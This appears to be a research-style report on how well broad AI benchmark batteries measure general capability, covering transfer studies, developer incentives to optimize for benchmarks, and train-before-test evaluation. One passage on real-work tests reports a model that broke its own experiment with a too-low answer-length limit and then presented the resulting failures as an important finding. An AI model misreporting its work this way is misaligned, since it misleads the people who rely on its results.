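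A general factor can also exist alongside narrower ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor across a leaderboard's benchmarks, along with content-related correlations that this factor didn't explain. For example, MMLU and GSM8K scores were more closely related than the general factor alone would predict, probably because MMLU includes science and mathematics questions. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares several such factor structures and warns that a more complicated one may fit the data better without being closer to the truth.

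The choice of tasks matters more than these technical decisions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three factors reflected how strictly a model refuses requests, and a benchmark of excessive refusal correlated negatively with the others in that group. A stricter model tends to do better on some of these tests and worse on another, so no single ability can raise all the scores. The premise of a shared ability is much more plausible for a battery of mathematics, coding and science than for one that also includes safety.

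A single number doesn't capture all the differences between models, even on capability benchmarks. Zhu held out each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. On four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* likewise supplements the general index with separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but worse elsewhere.

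### What changes when developers optimize for the index

All of these studies looked at models that developers had already built, so the correlations partly reflect how developers worked at the time. The relationship between two benchmarks can reverse in a different group of models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. The two correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, arguing that larger models do better on both benchmarks and that this hides the negative relationship in the smaller group. For a developer who has already chosen a model's size, the relationship may be closer to the negative one, so a change that improves one score could lower the other.

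Optimization can also change what causes the correlations without weakening them. Suppose a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is its general ability plus points from targeted preparation. Among past models, ability ranged from 20 to 80 points and preparation added no more than 5, so the average score predicted performance on untested tasks well. Now suppose the average score becomes important to investors. The leading developers' models all have an ability of about 70, and preparation adds between 0 and 20 points to each benchmark score, depending on the developer. As in the earlier case of developers who drill their models to different degrees, the dominant component now measures preparation, so a 10-point lead doesn't predict better performance on untested tasks.

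Some real components have already changed in this way. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in existing software, had a weight of 0.23 in Epoch AI's first component. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on it because gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The same can happen to a whole set of benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a diverse group of standard benchmarks stopped being a good proxy for general capability once researchers optimized for it directly.

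Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models because developers can optimize for the benchmarks in it. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a way to check for this. The check estimates a model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that developers have likely optimized for and once from benchmarks that they probably haven't, and then compares the gap between the two estimates with the gaps that arise by chance. This could expose a developer who targeted a few popular benchmarks, but not one who prepared equally for every benchmark in both groups, because that would produce no gap.

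## Whether gains on many tasks carry over to new ones

Researchers have tested whether gains on many tasks carry over to new ones by training systems on one set of tasks and measuring them on another. In studies of video games and language models, the results range from almost no transfer to a good deal of it.

### Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) proposed games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, as a test of general agents. An agent receives the screen image and the score and chooses the joystick movements. In the original design, the researchers adjusted each learning method's settings on five games, then ran it unchanged on 50 held-out games drawn at random from a list of suitable titles. The agent learned every game from scratch, so the experiment tested whether a learning method works on new games, not whether skill at one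 game helps with another.

Researchers later settled on a standard set of 57 games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on all of them, as Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57*. Earlier agents had high average scores but failed at a few games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning any points. Agent57 learns a range of strategies, from ones that mostly seek unfamiliar situations to ones that mostly collect points. A separate controller chooses which to use at each stage of training.

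The requirement to pass every game seems to have done some good here. Exploration and long-delayed rewards are problems far beyond Atari, and an agent could have earned a high average score without solving them. But Agent57 is a method that trains a separate network for each game, and each of the 57 networks can play only its own game. The method also learns slowly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) reports that it needed nearly 80 billion frames, which is about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

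A small change to a game can make a trained agent play badly. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN, an earlier DeepMind agent, on the default versions of several Atari games and tested it on variants built into the same cartridges, such as a road-crossing game with different traffic. The agent often did badly on the variants. Agent57 may handle such changes better, but its training does not reward it for doing well on versions of a game that it never plays.

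### How many levels an agent needs

An agent that always trains on the same levels can memorize them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen to measure this. Procgen consists of 16 simple video games that can generate a practically unlimited supply of new levels. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from the full range the games can produce.

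In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in most Atari games. Their training scores rose, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing.

Procgen shows that variety can force an agent to learn a game instead of a sequence of moves, but that this may take a lot of variety. Agents trained on ten thousand levels of one game became competent at new levels of that game, which had the same rules and the same kinds of objects. The agents again learned each game separately, so Procgen offers no evidence that practice at 15 games would help with a sixteenth.

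In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional world where a generator varied both the landscape and the rules of the game. The final agents had practiced on 3.4 million different tasks. They made progress on nearly all of the held-out tasks that a person could solve, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. This is much stronger evidence for transfer than the Atari results, because the games were new. Still, every game took place in the same world, with the same physics and the same few actions.

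### Instruction tuning

A language model can attempt any task described in words, so researchers can test one model on very different tasks. Instruction tuning is extra training on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "translate this sentence" or "does the second sentence follow from the first?" In 2021, two groups tested whether it helps with tasks not included in that training.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks. To test FLAN on one cluster, they removed the whole cluster from training, so a high score couldn't come from practice on a near-identical dataset. FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

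They also held out three clusters (inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions) and added the other seven to the training one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out clusters rose from about 50% after one training cluster to about 63% after seven, and had not clearly leveled off, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing. The benefit also depended on model size. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

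T0, from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* by Sanh, Webson and colleagues, has 11 billion parameters and a different design, and it did benefit from training on many tasks. It matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median score rose at each step on all five of the inference datasets they checked. However, the model did not consistently become less sensitive to the wording of a question.

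These experiments support the premise that gains carry over to new tasks. However, a large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before instruction tuning, so the tuning may mostly teach it to recognize what a question asks for and to use what it has already learned. That helps users, but a model that already follows instructions well is unlikely to gain as much from another 55 datasets.

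### Targeting ten benchmarks or a different thirty-nine

Researchers at Apple tested something closer to what a developer does when optimizing for a battery. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, they chose training text for its similarity to benchmark questions and trained more than 500 models to measure the effect.

The method first converts the benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers. It then ranks the sampled documents by their similarity to each benchmark question and scores each document based on its best rank for any question. Finally, it trains a simple classifier to recognize high-scoring documents and uses it to sort the entire collection, of which the researchers usually kept the top 10%. The method targets the benchmarks without deliberately leaking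 test questions, since the researchers used only practice questions from the benchmarks they tested on. They also filtered one of their two text collections to remove documents that overlapped with the test questions.

They used two sets of benchmarks that shared no tests. One had ten standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and the other had 39. For comparison, they used DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favors text resembling clear explanations and answers to instructions. The table gives average accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) from the decontaminated collection.

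| How the training text was chosen | The ten standard benchmarks | The 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |

Targeting the ten benchmarks worked well on those ten. In smaller runs, the method reached the same average as DCLM-Baseline with 55% of the computation. But on the other 39 benchmarks, the resulting model was about two points worse than one trained with the general-purpose filter, so a developer looking only at the ten scores would have chosen the model that was worse on the rest.

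Targeting the 39 benchmarks had no such drawback. On the ten benchmarks it had not targeted, that model scored 1.7 points higher than a model trained on unfiltered text and 0.2 points higher than DCLM-Baseline. The 0.2-point gain is small enough that broad targeting roughly matched a good general filter rather than surpassing it. DCLM-Baseline also isn't a neutral comparison. Its builders chose their filter by testing candidates on benchmarks, and the 39 benchmarks come from the same project's evaluation suite, so the filter may have had an advantage on them.

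Each targeted model had an advantage on the benchmarks it was aimed at. On the other model's benchmarks, the model aimed at 39 did better relative to the ordinary filter than the model aimed at ten. This fits the idea that breadth encourages transferable improvement, though the two sets differ in content as well as size, and the ten may be unusually narrow for their number.

The Apple researchers tested the effect of the number of benchmarks more directly by putting the 39 benchmarks in two random orders and targeting progressively more of them. In both orders and both text collections, performance on the ten held-out benchmarks stagnated between one and five targets and then rose fairly steadily. If this pattern holds more generally, going from one benchmark to five may add little protection, and a battery needs to be considerably larger before its breadth begins to help.

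However, a narrow target did almost as well in shorter training runs. A model trained on text similar to the 39 benchmarks averaged 60.9% on the ten, compared with 60.4% for text similar to DM Mathematics, a collection of generated school mathematics problems. Unfiltered text gave 56.0%, and text similar to computer code from GitHub gave 52.3%. It's surprising that the first two results were so close. Perhaps both targets led the classifier to select text that contains questions and answers. A well-chosen single target may provide some of the apparent benefit of breadth.

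The researchers also targeted each of the ten benchmarks alone, which shows how much a gain on one carries over to others. Choosing text for ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, also raised scores on harder science questions and on MMLU. Choosing text for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, produced the best score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, slightly ahead of targeting Lambada itself. But the model trained on that text scored 27.7% on MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing and 53.0% when MMLU was the target. Half of the ten single targets produced a lower average score than unfiltered text did, while targeting all ten together produced the highest average.

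### Training on one kind of programming task

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, whose own tests check a model's changes to the code. Developers often fine-tune models on trajectories, which are records of an AI agent working through problems like these step by step. If such training improved programming ability in general, it should help with other programming tasks, especially in the same projects.

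Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They chose Django, a framework for building websites, because 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from it. They built three tasks from one version of its code. In generation, a model writes the body of a function from its description. In completion, it writes the second half after seeing the first. In repair, it finds and fixes a function that someone has broken. There were 359 test items, and the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles, as a more distant fourth test.

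They compared seven publicly available models trained for SWE-bench, each with the model it was trained from. All seven had improved on SWE-bench Verified, by 13 to 33 points. On the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Skywork-SWE, for example, rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 41.8% on repair, although repair looks much like a smaller version of the same job.

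The results differed by task, which the averages don't show. Six of the seven models improved at generation, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, while six got worse at completion and six got worse at repair. There may therefore have been a little transfer to generation. But a gain of 2.5 points is only nine items out of 359, and each model had a single attempt per item, so the smaller changes are weak evidence.

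SWE-agent-LM-7B dropped from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation, partly because it no longer followed the instructions about how to answer. Some of the largest declines, like this one, don't reflect lost programming knowledge. Most of the other models followed the required format but still didn't improve.

Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models on each of the three Django tasks, making six versions. Every version improved on the task it was trained on, in one case by 23 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. Three of the five gains were again on generation, and two of those three were in models trained on repair. Repair involves writing out a complete, correct function, which may explain why some of that training carried over to generation.

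The Django tests may be unfair to models trained as agents, because they lack the tools that let a model search through files, run programs and try again on SWE-bench Verified. Training may have taught the models to explore a large project, a useful skill that a single written answer cannot show. Even then, the gain would not be in general programming ability, because the models became no better at writing or repairing functions when given the relevant file.

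The study is less informative about broad batteries, because each model trained on a single kind of task. It did not test whether a model trained on generation, completion and repair together would improve on a fourth task. It does show that a gain on one component may bring little improvement elsewhere. A developer who raised scores on forty components by training for each one separately could end up with something close to the drilled model in the earlier thought experiment, excellent on the battery and little better at anything else.

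### Many environments for reinforcement learning

Of the seven public models in the Django study, only DeepSWE-Preview had more gains than declines. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The other approach is to have the model imitate recorded solutions. DeepSWE-Preview's gains on the three Django tasks were 0.3, 0.8 and 4.5 points, which is weak evidence by itself, but there are other reasons to think the training method matters.

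Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Training the model to imitate solutions reduced its success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. However, changing the value of three cards is a very small change to the task, and a gain of 3.5 points is modest.

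Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between less similar tasks in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled about 92,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and table reading, and compared training on the same subject with training on other subjects. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the model practiced other subjects, while performance in logic puzzles, simulation and table reading improved substantially only when the model practiced those subjects directly. They suggest that the first three subjects are common in the text language models first train on, so practice in other subjects can bring out knowledge the model already has. If so, transfer is weakest for unfamiliar tasks, where users of a battery most need it.

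AI companies now build or buy large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, many of them for particular industries. It is unknown how far the gains from training on these environments carry over to new tasks. Steve Newman, a software developer quoted by Epoch AI, said one of the "trillion dollar questions" is how far a company can get by putting an enormous number of tasks into the training data.

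Whether gains carry over might not matter much to most customers at first, because a company with enough money could keep adding environments until the model handled almost everything people commonly ask for. But if little carries over, then in Epoch AI's words, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for," and progress would stop when the spending stopped.

### From benchmark scores to real work

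Held-out benchmarks, like other benchmarks, usually have short questions and answers that a program can check. Epoch AI has therefore begun testing models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. People grade the output against the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the requirements, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

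Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first large round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The two were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but had different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the mathematics scale than on the software scale, where Fable 5.1 led it by three.

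In November, Epoch AI tested the next versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. Success on many benchmarks was therefore not enough to make either of those two an acceptable substitute for Epoch AI's staff.

The October scores fit the idea that benchmark gains carry over, because the two leading models were close on both the index and the work tasks. But two models and 11 tasks are too few to establish a pattern. A few tasks can also decide the ranking. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a model that scores 60 points higher than another on three tasks and the same on the rest leads by 16 points overall. The tasks also come from a single organization with its own preferences in charts and research, and another employer might grade the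 same output differently.

In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on a broader set of 206 work tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but described it as bad at software engineering. A model can therefore lead on a varied set of work tasks and still be a poor choice for one kind of work.

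One comparison of this kind can show that a high index score doesn't guarantee acceptable work on a particular employer's tasks, but not how much of the models' progress on benchmarks carried over. The models may have become much better at the work and still fall short of the standard, or they may have improved mainly on the benchmarks. Finding out would require testing several successive versions of each model on many employers' tasks and checking whether gains on the index predict gains on those tasks.

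In the October round, Hong and colleagues found the models stronger at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgment. Asked to run a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's. A battery of questions with checkable answers puts little pressure on developers to fix such problems, because models rarely earn points for noticing that a result makes no sense.

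### Number, variety and closeness

More training tasks usually help, but each addition tends to help less. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, trained models on up to 757 language tasks and tested them on 119 others. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling improved it by about the same amount. More examples of the same task hardly helped after the first 64. A fixed amount of training data is therefore better spread across many tasks than concentrated in a few.

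Adding tasks stops helping when the new ones resemble the old ones. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) finetuned models on up to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the improvement on held-out benchmarks came with the first 282. They suggest that the later tasks may not have been very diverse, or that the model had by then learned to express most of what it already knew. Similarly, adding a fifth set of multiple-choice science questions to a battery that already has four gives developers little reason to improve anything new.

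How close a new task is to the practiced ones seems to matter most, though what counts as close is hard to predict. Practice on easy science questions helped with hard ones, but practice on fixing whole software projects did not help with fixing single functions from the same projects. Tasks on the same subject can differ in answer format, available tools or number of steps, and any of these differences may stop a gain from carrying over. A battery's builders therefore have to measure transfer rather than assume it because a new task sounds similar to one they already have.

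Transfer also depends on how a developer optimizes. In the Apple study, broad targeting changed the text from which a model learned nearly everything, and the benefits extended to benchmarks that nobody had targeted. In the Django study, narrow training at the end of a model's development produced large gains that were mostly limited to the tasks it targeted. The transfer premise is therefore plausible for a developer who responds to a varied battery as in the Apple study, but much less plausible for one who trains a finished model on each component in turn, even though both could report the same score.

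## When breadth makes general improvement the better investment

The cost premise is that targeting each component of a battery separately takes more resources than improving the model in general. Developers divide money, computing power and staff between the two, so the value of breadth depends on how that division changes as a battery grows.

### The multitask problem

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem inside firms, where an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, as in the earlier example of a school rated only on reading and arithmetic.

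Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this framework to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer first decides how much each test item counts. A developer then decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining (the initial training on a huge amount of text), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning. The resulting scores are:

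y = Aa + ε

Here a lists the developer's effort on each activity, and y lists the scores on the items. The table A gives the points that one unit of effort on each activity adds to each item. The last term, ε, is noise, since two training runs with the same effort can produce different scores. Another table, Σ, gives the size of the noise on each item and how strongly it is correlated across items.

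Effort a has a quadratic cost, ½aᵀCa, where C determines how costly each activity is. With a single activity and C equal to 1, one unit of effort costs 0.5 and two units cost 2, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

The designer publishes a weighted sum of the item scores, with weights v. The developer increases each activity until a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to the published score. The expected item scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. M measures how easily effort raises the item scores. Its entry for a pair of items is large when the same activities raise both scores.

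The designer wants to maximize the social value of the scores, minus the cost of the developer's effort and of the risk that the effort won't pay off. If w lists the value to society of a point on each item, and r measures how strongly the developer dislikes risk, the best weights are:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For a single item with improvability x and noise variance s, this simplifies to v* = w × x / (x + rs). If x is 4 and rs is 1, the item should count for 80% of its social value. If rs rises to 4, the item should count for only 50%, because rewarding a noisy item exposes the developer to more risk. Without noise, the weights should equal the social values. Counting every item equally, as is usual, is therefore ideal only in special cases, such as when all items are equally valuable and noise is negligible.

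This framework is less suited to the problem of gaming. It treats every gain on an item as valuable, whatever produced it, and when noise matters it gives more weight to items that are easier to improve. A designer worried about gaming might want to give those items less weight, since they may be easy to improve only because test preparation works well on them.

### An audit of real test items

Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and noise for the items in OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers where they would like AI to take over or assist with tasks. Few items tested activities where workers wanted both. Every mathematics item rated lower than at least one general-knowledge item on both measures. A survey of consumers or scientists might have given different results.

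To estimate how easily items could be improved, the researchers compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35.4%, and pretraining for 14.3%. Items in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Haupt and colleagues suggest that equal weights therefore encourage developers to focus on items that respond to fine-tuning.

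This would be a serious problem for the cost premise if fine-tuning meant targeting and pretraining meant general improvement, but the distinction in the audit isn't that clean. All of the fine-tuning examples were mathematics problems, so they didn't target most of the test items. The estimated price of fine-tuning, $0.0002 per example, covers writing the example but not the computation to train on it. Fine-tuning and pretraining also each raise scores on many items at once, so a developer would compare the total gain per dollar, which can favor pretraining even if it is rarely the cheapest way to improve any single item. Finally, the models were far smaller than those of leading developers.

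### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows how breadth changes a developer's choice. A battery has m equally weighted tasks, and the developer earns one unit of reward for each point of the average score. It can put effort into three things:

- General improvement raises every task, inside and outside the battery, by α points per unit of effort.
- Separate targeting raises one task by β points per unit.
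- A shared trick raises every task in the battery by γ points per unit, but nothing outside it.

Practicing a question format that the whole battery uses could be such a trick. The cost of each kind of effort is half the square of the amount of effort, and the developer bears a separate cost for each task it targets.

If the developer puts g units into general improvement, the average rises by αg at a cost of g²/2. The best choice is g = α, which raises every task by α². Putting t units into targeting one task adds only βt/m to the average, because that task is one of m. The best choice is t = β/m, which raises the task by β²/m. By the same reasoning, the shared trick raises every battery task by γ². The share of the score gain that comes from general improvement is therefore:

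general share = α² / (α² + β²/m + γ²)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 3, so a unit of targeted effort raises the score on its own task three times as much as a unit of general effort does.

| Tasks in the battery | Gain per task from general improvement | Gain per task from targeting | General share without a trick (γ = 0) | General share with a trick (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
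| 9 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 48% |

If no trick works across tasks, a broader battery increases the share of the gain that comes from general improvement, as its supporters hope. General improvement accounts for a tenth of the gain on a single benchmark and nine tenths with 90 tasks. The rest comes from preparing for the test. The two contribute equally when m = (β/α)², so if targeting were ten times as effective as general effort on its own task, a battery would need 100 tasks to reach that balance.

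However, the developer does no more general work for 90 tasks than for one. The wider battery only removes the reason for targeting, which makes the score a better guide to ability but doesn't improve the model. If the developer has a fixed budget, though, the money it no longer spends on targeting goes into general improvement, and moving from one task to 90 triples the general effort. Breadth is therefore more likely to change what developers build when they are short of staff or computing power.

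If a shared trick is as effective as general effort, the general share never exceeds 50%, however many tasks the battery has. Evaluators can't detect the problem from the battery's scores, because the trick and general improvement both raise every task's score by the same amount. In the matrix M, the entry for any two different tasks is α² + γ², so a developer with no trick and better general methods could produce the same entries. Testing on a task outside the battery would show the difference, since only general improvement raises the score there.

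### Bigger rewards and cheaper targeting

A broad battery may also be more prestigious than a narrow one. Suppose the reward for each point of the average grows in proportion to m. All the gains in the example are then m times as large, so the general share stays at 91%. But the developer now targets each of the 90 tasks as heavily as it would target a single benchmark, adding 9 points to each. Keeping the share at 91% therefore requires 90 points of general improvement, which research may not be able to deliver however large the reward. If general work can add at most 9 points in the time available, the share falls to 50%.

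The case weakens more directly when targeting takes fewer resources. If targeting a task takes a tenth of the resources, the battery needs 90 tasks instead of nine before general improvement accounts for half the gain. Breadth may not help at all if the developer can reuse its tools from one task to the next. If doubling the number of tasks halves the resources needed to target each one, general improvement's share of the gain stays at 10% for a battery of any size.

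Developers can reuse the data selection method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* to target more benchmarks. They only need to add each new benchmark's questions to the list of targets, so the effort hardly depends on the number of benchmarks. But targeting a broad set of benchmarks with this method also improved results on other benchmarks, so part of that effort counts as general improvement.

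The exact numbers also depend on the quadratic costs, which make the first bit of targeting on each task almost free and so encourage the developer to target every task a little. If every unit of effort cost the same, a developer with a fixed budget would spend all of it on targeting when the battery had fewer than three tasks, and all of it on general improvement when it had more than three. Adding tasks would still favor general improvement, but the switch would come earlier and be complete.

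Unequal weights reduce the protection too. If ten of the 90 tasks carry 60% of the weight, the developer concentrates its targeting on those ten, and general improvement accounts for about 75% of the gain in the weighted score instead of 91%.

### Preparing every model before the test

An evaluator can also make targeting each benchmark less effective instead of adding benchmarks. If β fell from 3 to 0.3 in the example, general improvement would account for 92% of the gain on a single benchmark, about the same share as with 90 tasks and β at 3.

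One way to achieve this is to train all the models on the same practice material before testing them, so that a developer's own preparation adds little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for two benchmarks, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended it to 24 benchmarks and 61 models in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then scored each copy on the same benchmark's test questions.

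The rankings became much more consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two benchmarks put all the models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs of models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before the fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, had one of the largest increases, with its average τ against the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

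Equal preparation also strengthened the common factor in the scores. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% after it. If differences in preparation had been the main cause of the common factor among these models, equal preparation should have weakened it. But some of the smaller dimensions may have reflected which tests each developer had prepared for.

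Fine-tuning itself may have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuned scores therefore seem to reflect something the models already had. Part of it is probably scale, since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and the dominant dimension rose with pretraining compute. Agreement might be lower among the leading models, which are closer in size.

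LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, already ranks models this way. However, many newer benchmarks come without training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that works without a training set. It trains each model on one benchmark item, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining questions before scoring the model on them. This made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another benchmark of mathematical word problems, much more similar.

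Fine-tuning models before testing them also changes what the score measures. The score shows what a model can do with practice, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt the model to its own work. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs to know how well it performs without that practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. Fine-tuning probably wouldn't remove the advantage of a model that had memorized the test answers, since it only gives the other models practice with similar questions.

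### When preparation stops paying

Developers may change their behavior once they know that the evaluator will prepare every model. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes this as a game. The evaluator first announces how much fine-tuning it will give every model. The developers then choose how much preparation of their own to add, and each earns a reward based on its rank, minus the cost of its preparation. Every model has a latent quality, which the developers know but the evaluator can't see.

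Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual way of running benchmarks generally has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can do better by changing only its own effort. For example, suppose two models would score 70 and 69 without preparation, first place is worth 100 more than second, and each extra point costs 10. The second developer can take the lead by spending a little over 10. The first responds, and they keep outspending each other until the second would have to spend more than 100 to get ahead. The second then stops preparing, so the first no longer needs to prepare either. But once both have stopped, the second can again take the lead for a little over 10.

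The general proof follows the same logic. A developer in last place gains nothing from preparation that leaves it last, so in an equilibrium it does none. The next developer up can then stop preparing without losing its place, and so on to the top, so the only possible equilibrium has nobody preparing. This equilibrium exists exactly when no developer can overtake the model just above its own for less than the extra reward, and in it the models rank by latent quality. The proof covers only developers who settle on a fixed amount of effort, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which they choose at random.

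Fine-tuning every model first makes it harder for one to overtake another, because further training has diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. They fitted a curve to each model's progress and used it to calculate how many additional steps the model would need to overtake the next larger one. Without any shared fine-tuning, 18 steps were enough for at least one model to do so. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 more.

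The larger number is an extrapolation to more than 100 times beyond the longest training run. The models also differed more than close competitors usually do, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Two nearly equal models would need less extra training to change places. On HellaSwag, the smaller models couldn't catch up with the larger ones at all, so there was no incentive to prepare. The figures show that shared fine-tuning can greatly increase the extra training needed to overtake another model, but not how much a leading developer would need to overtake a close rival.

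An evaluator may need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues work through a case in which a developer would run up to 1,000 training steps to move up one rank, and the lower model could catch up in about 14. The better model learned much faster from the same training, so about four steps of shared fine-tuning were enough to make overtaking it not worthwhile. If the two had learned at almost the same rate, the formula would give roughly 70 steps.

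These results depend on several assumptions. With the same preparation, a better model must always score higher. Preparation must have diminishing returns and eventually stop helping. The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a better one must not shrink as the target score rises. These patterns held in the Qwen experiments on nine benchmarks, with a few exceptions. The game also treats the evaluator's fine-tuning and the developer's preparation as interchangeable, so a developer that finds a kind of preparation the evaluator's practice material doesn't provide may still gain an advantage.

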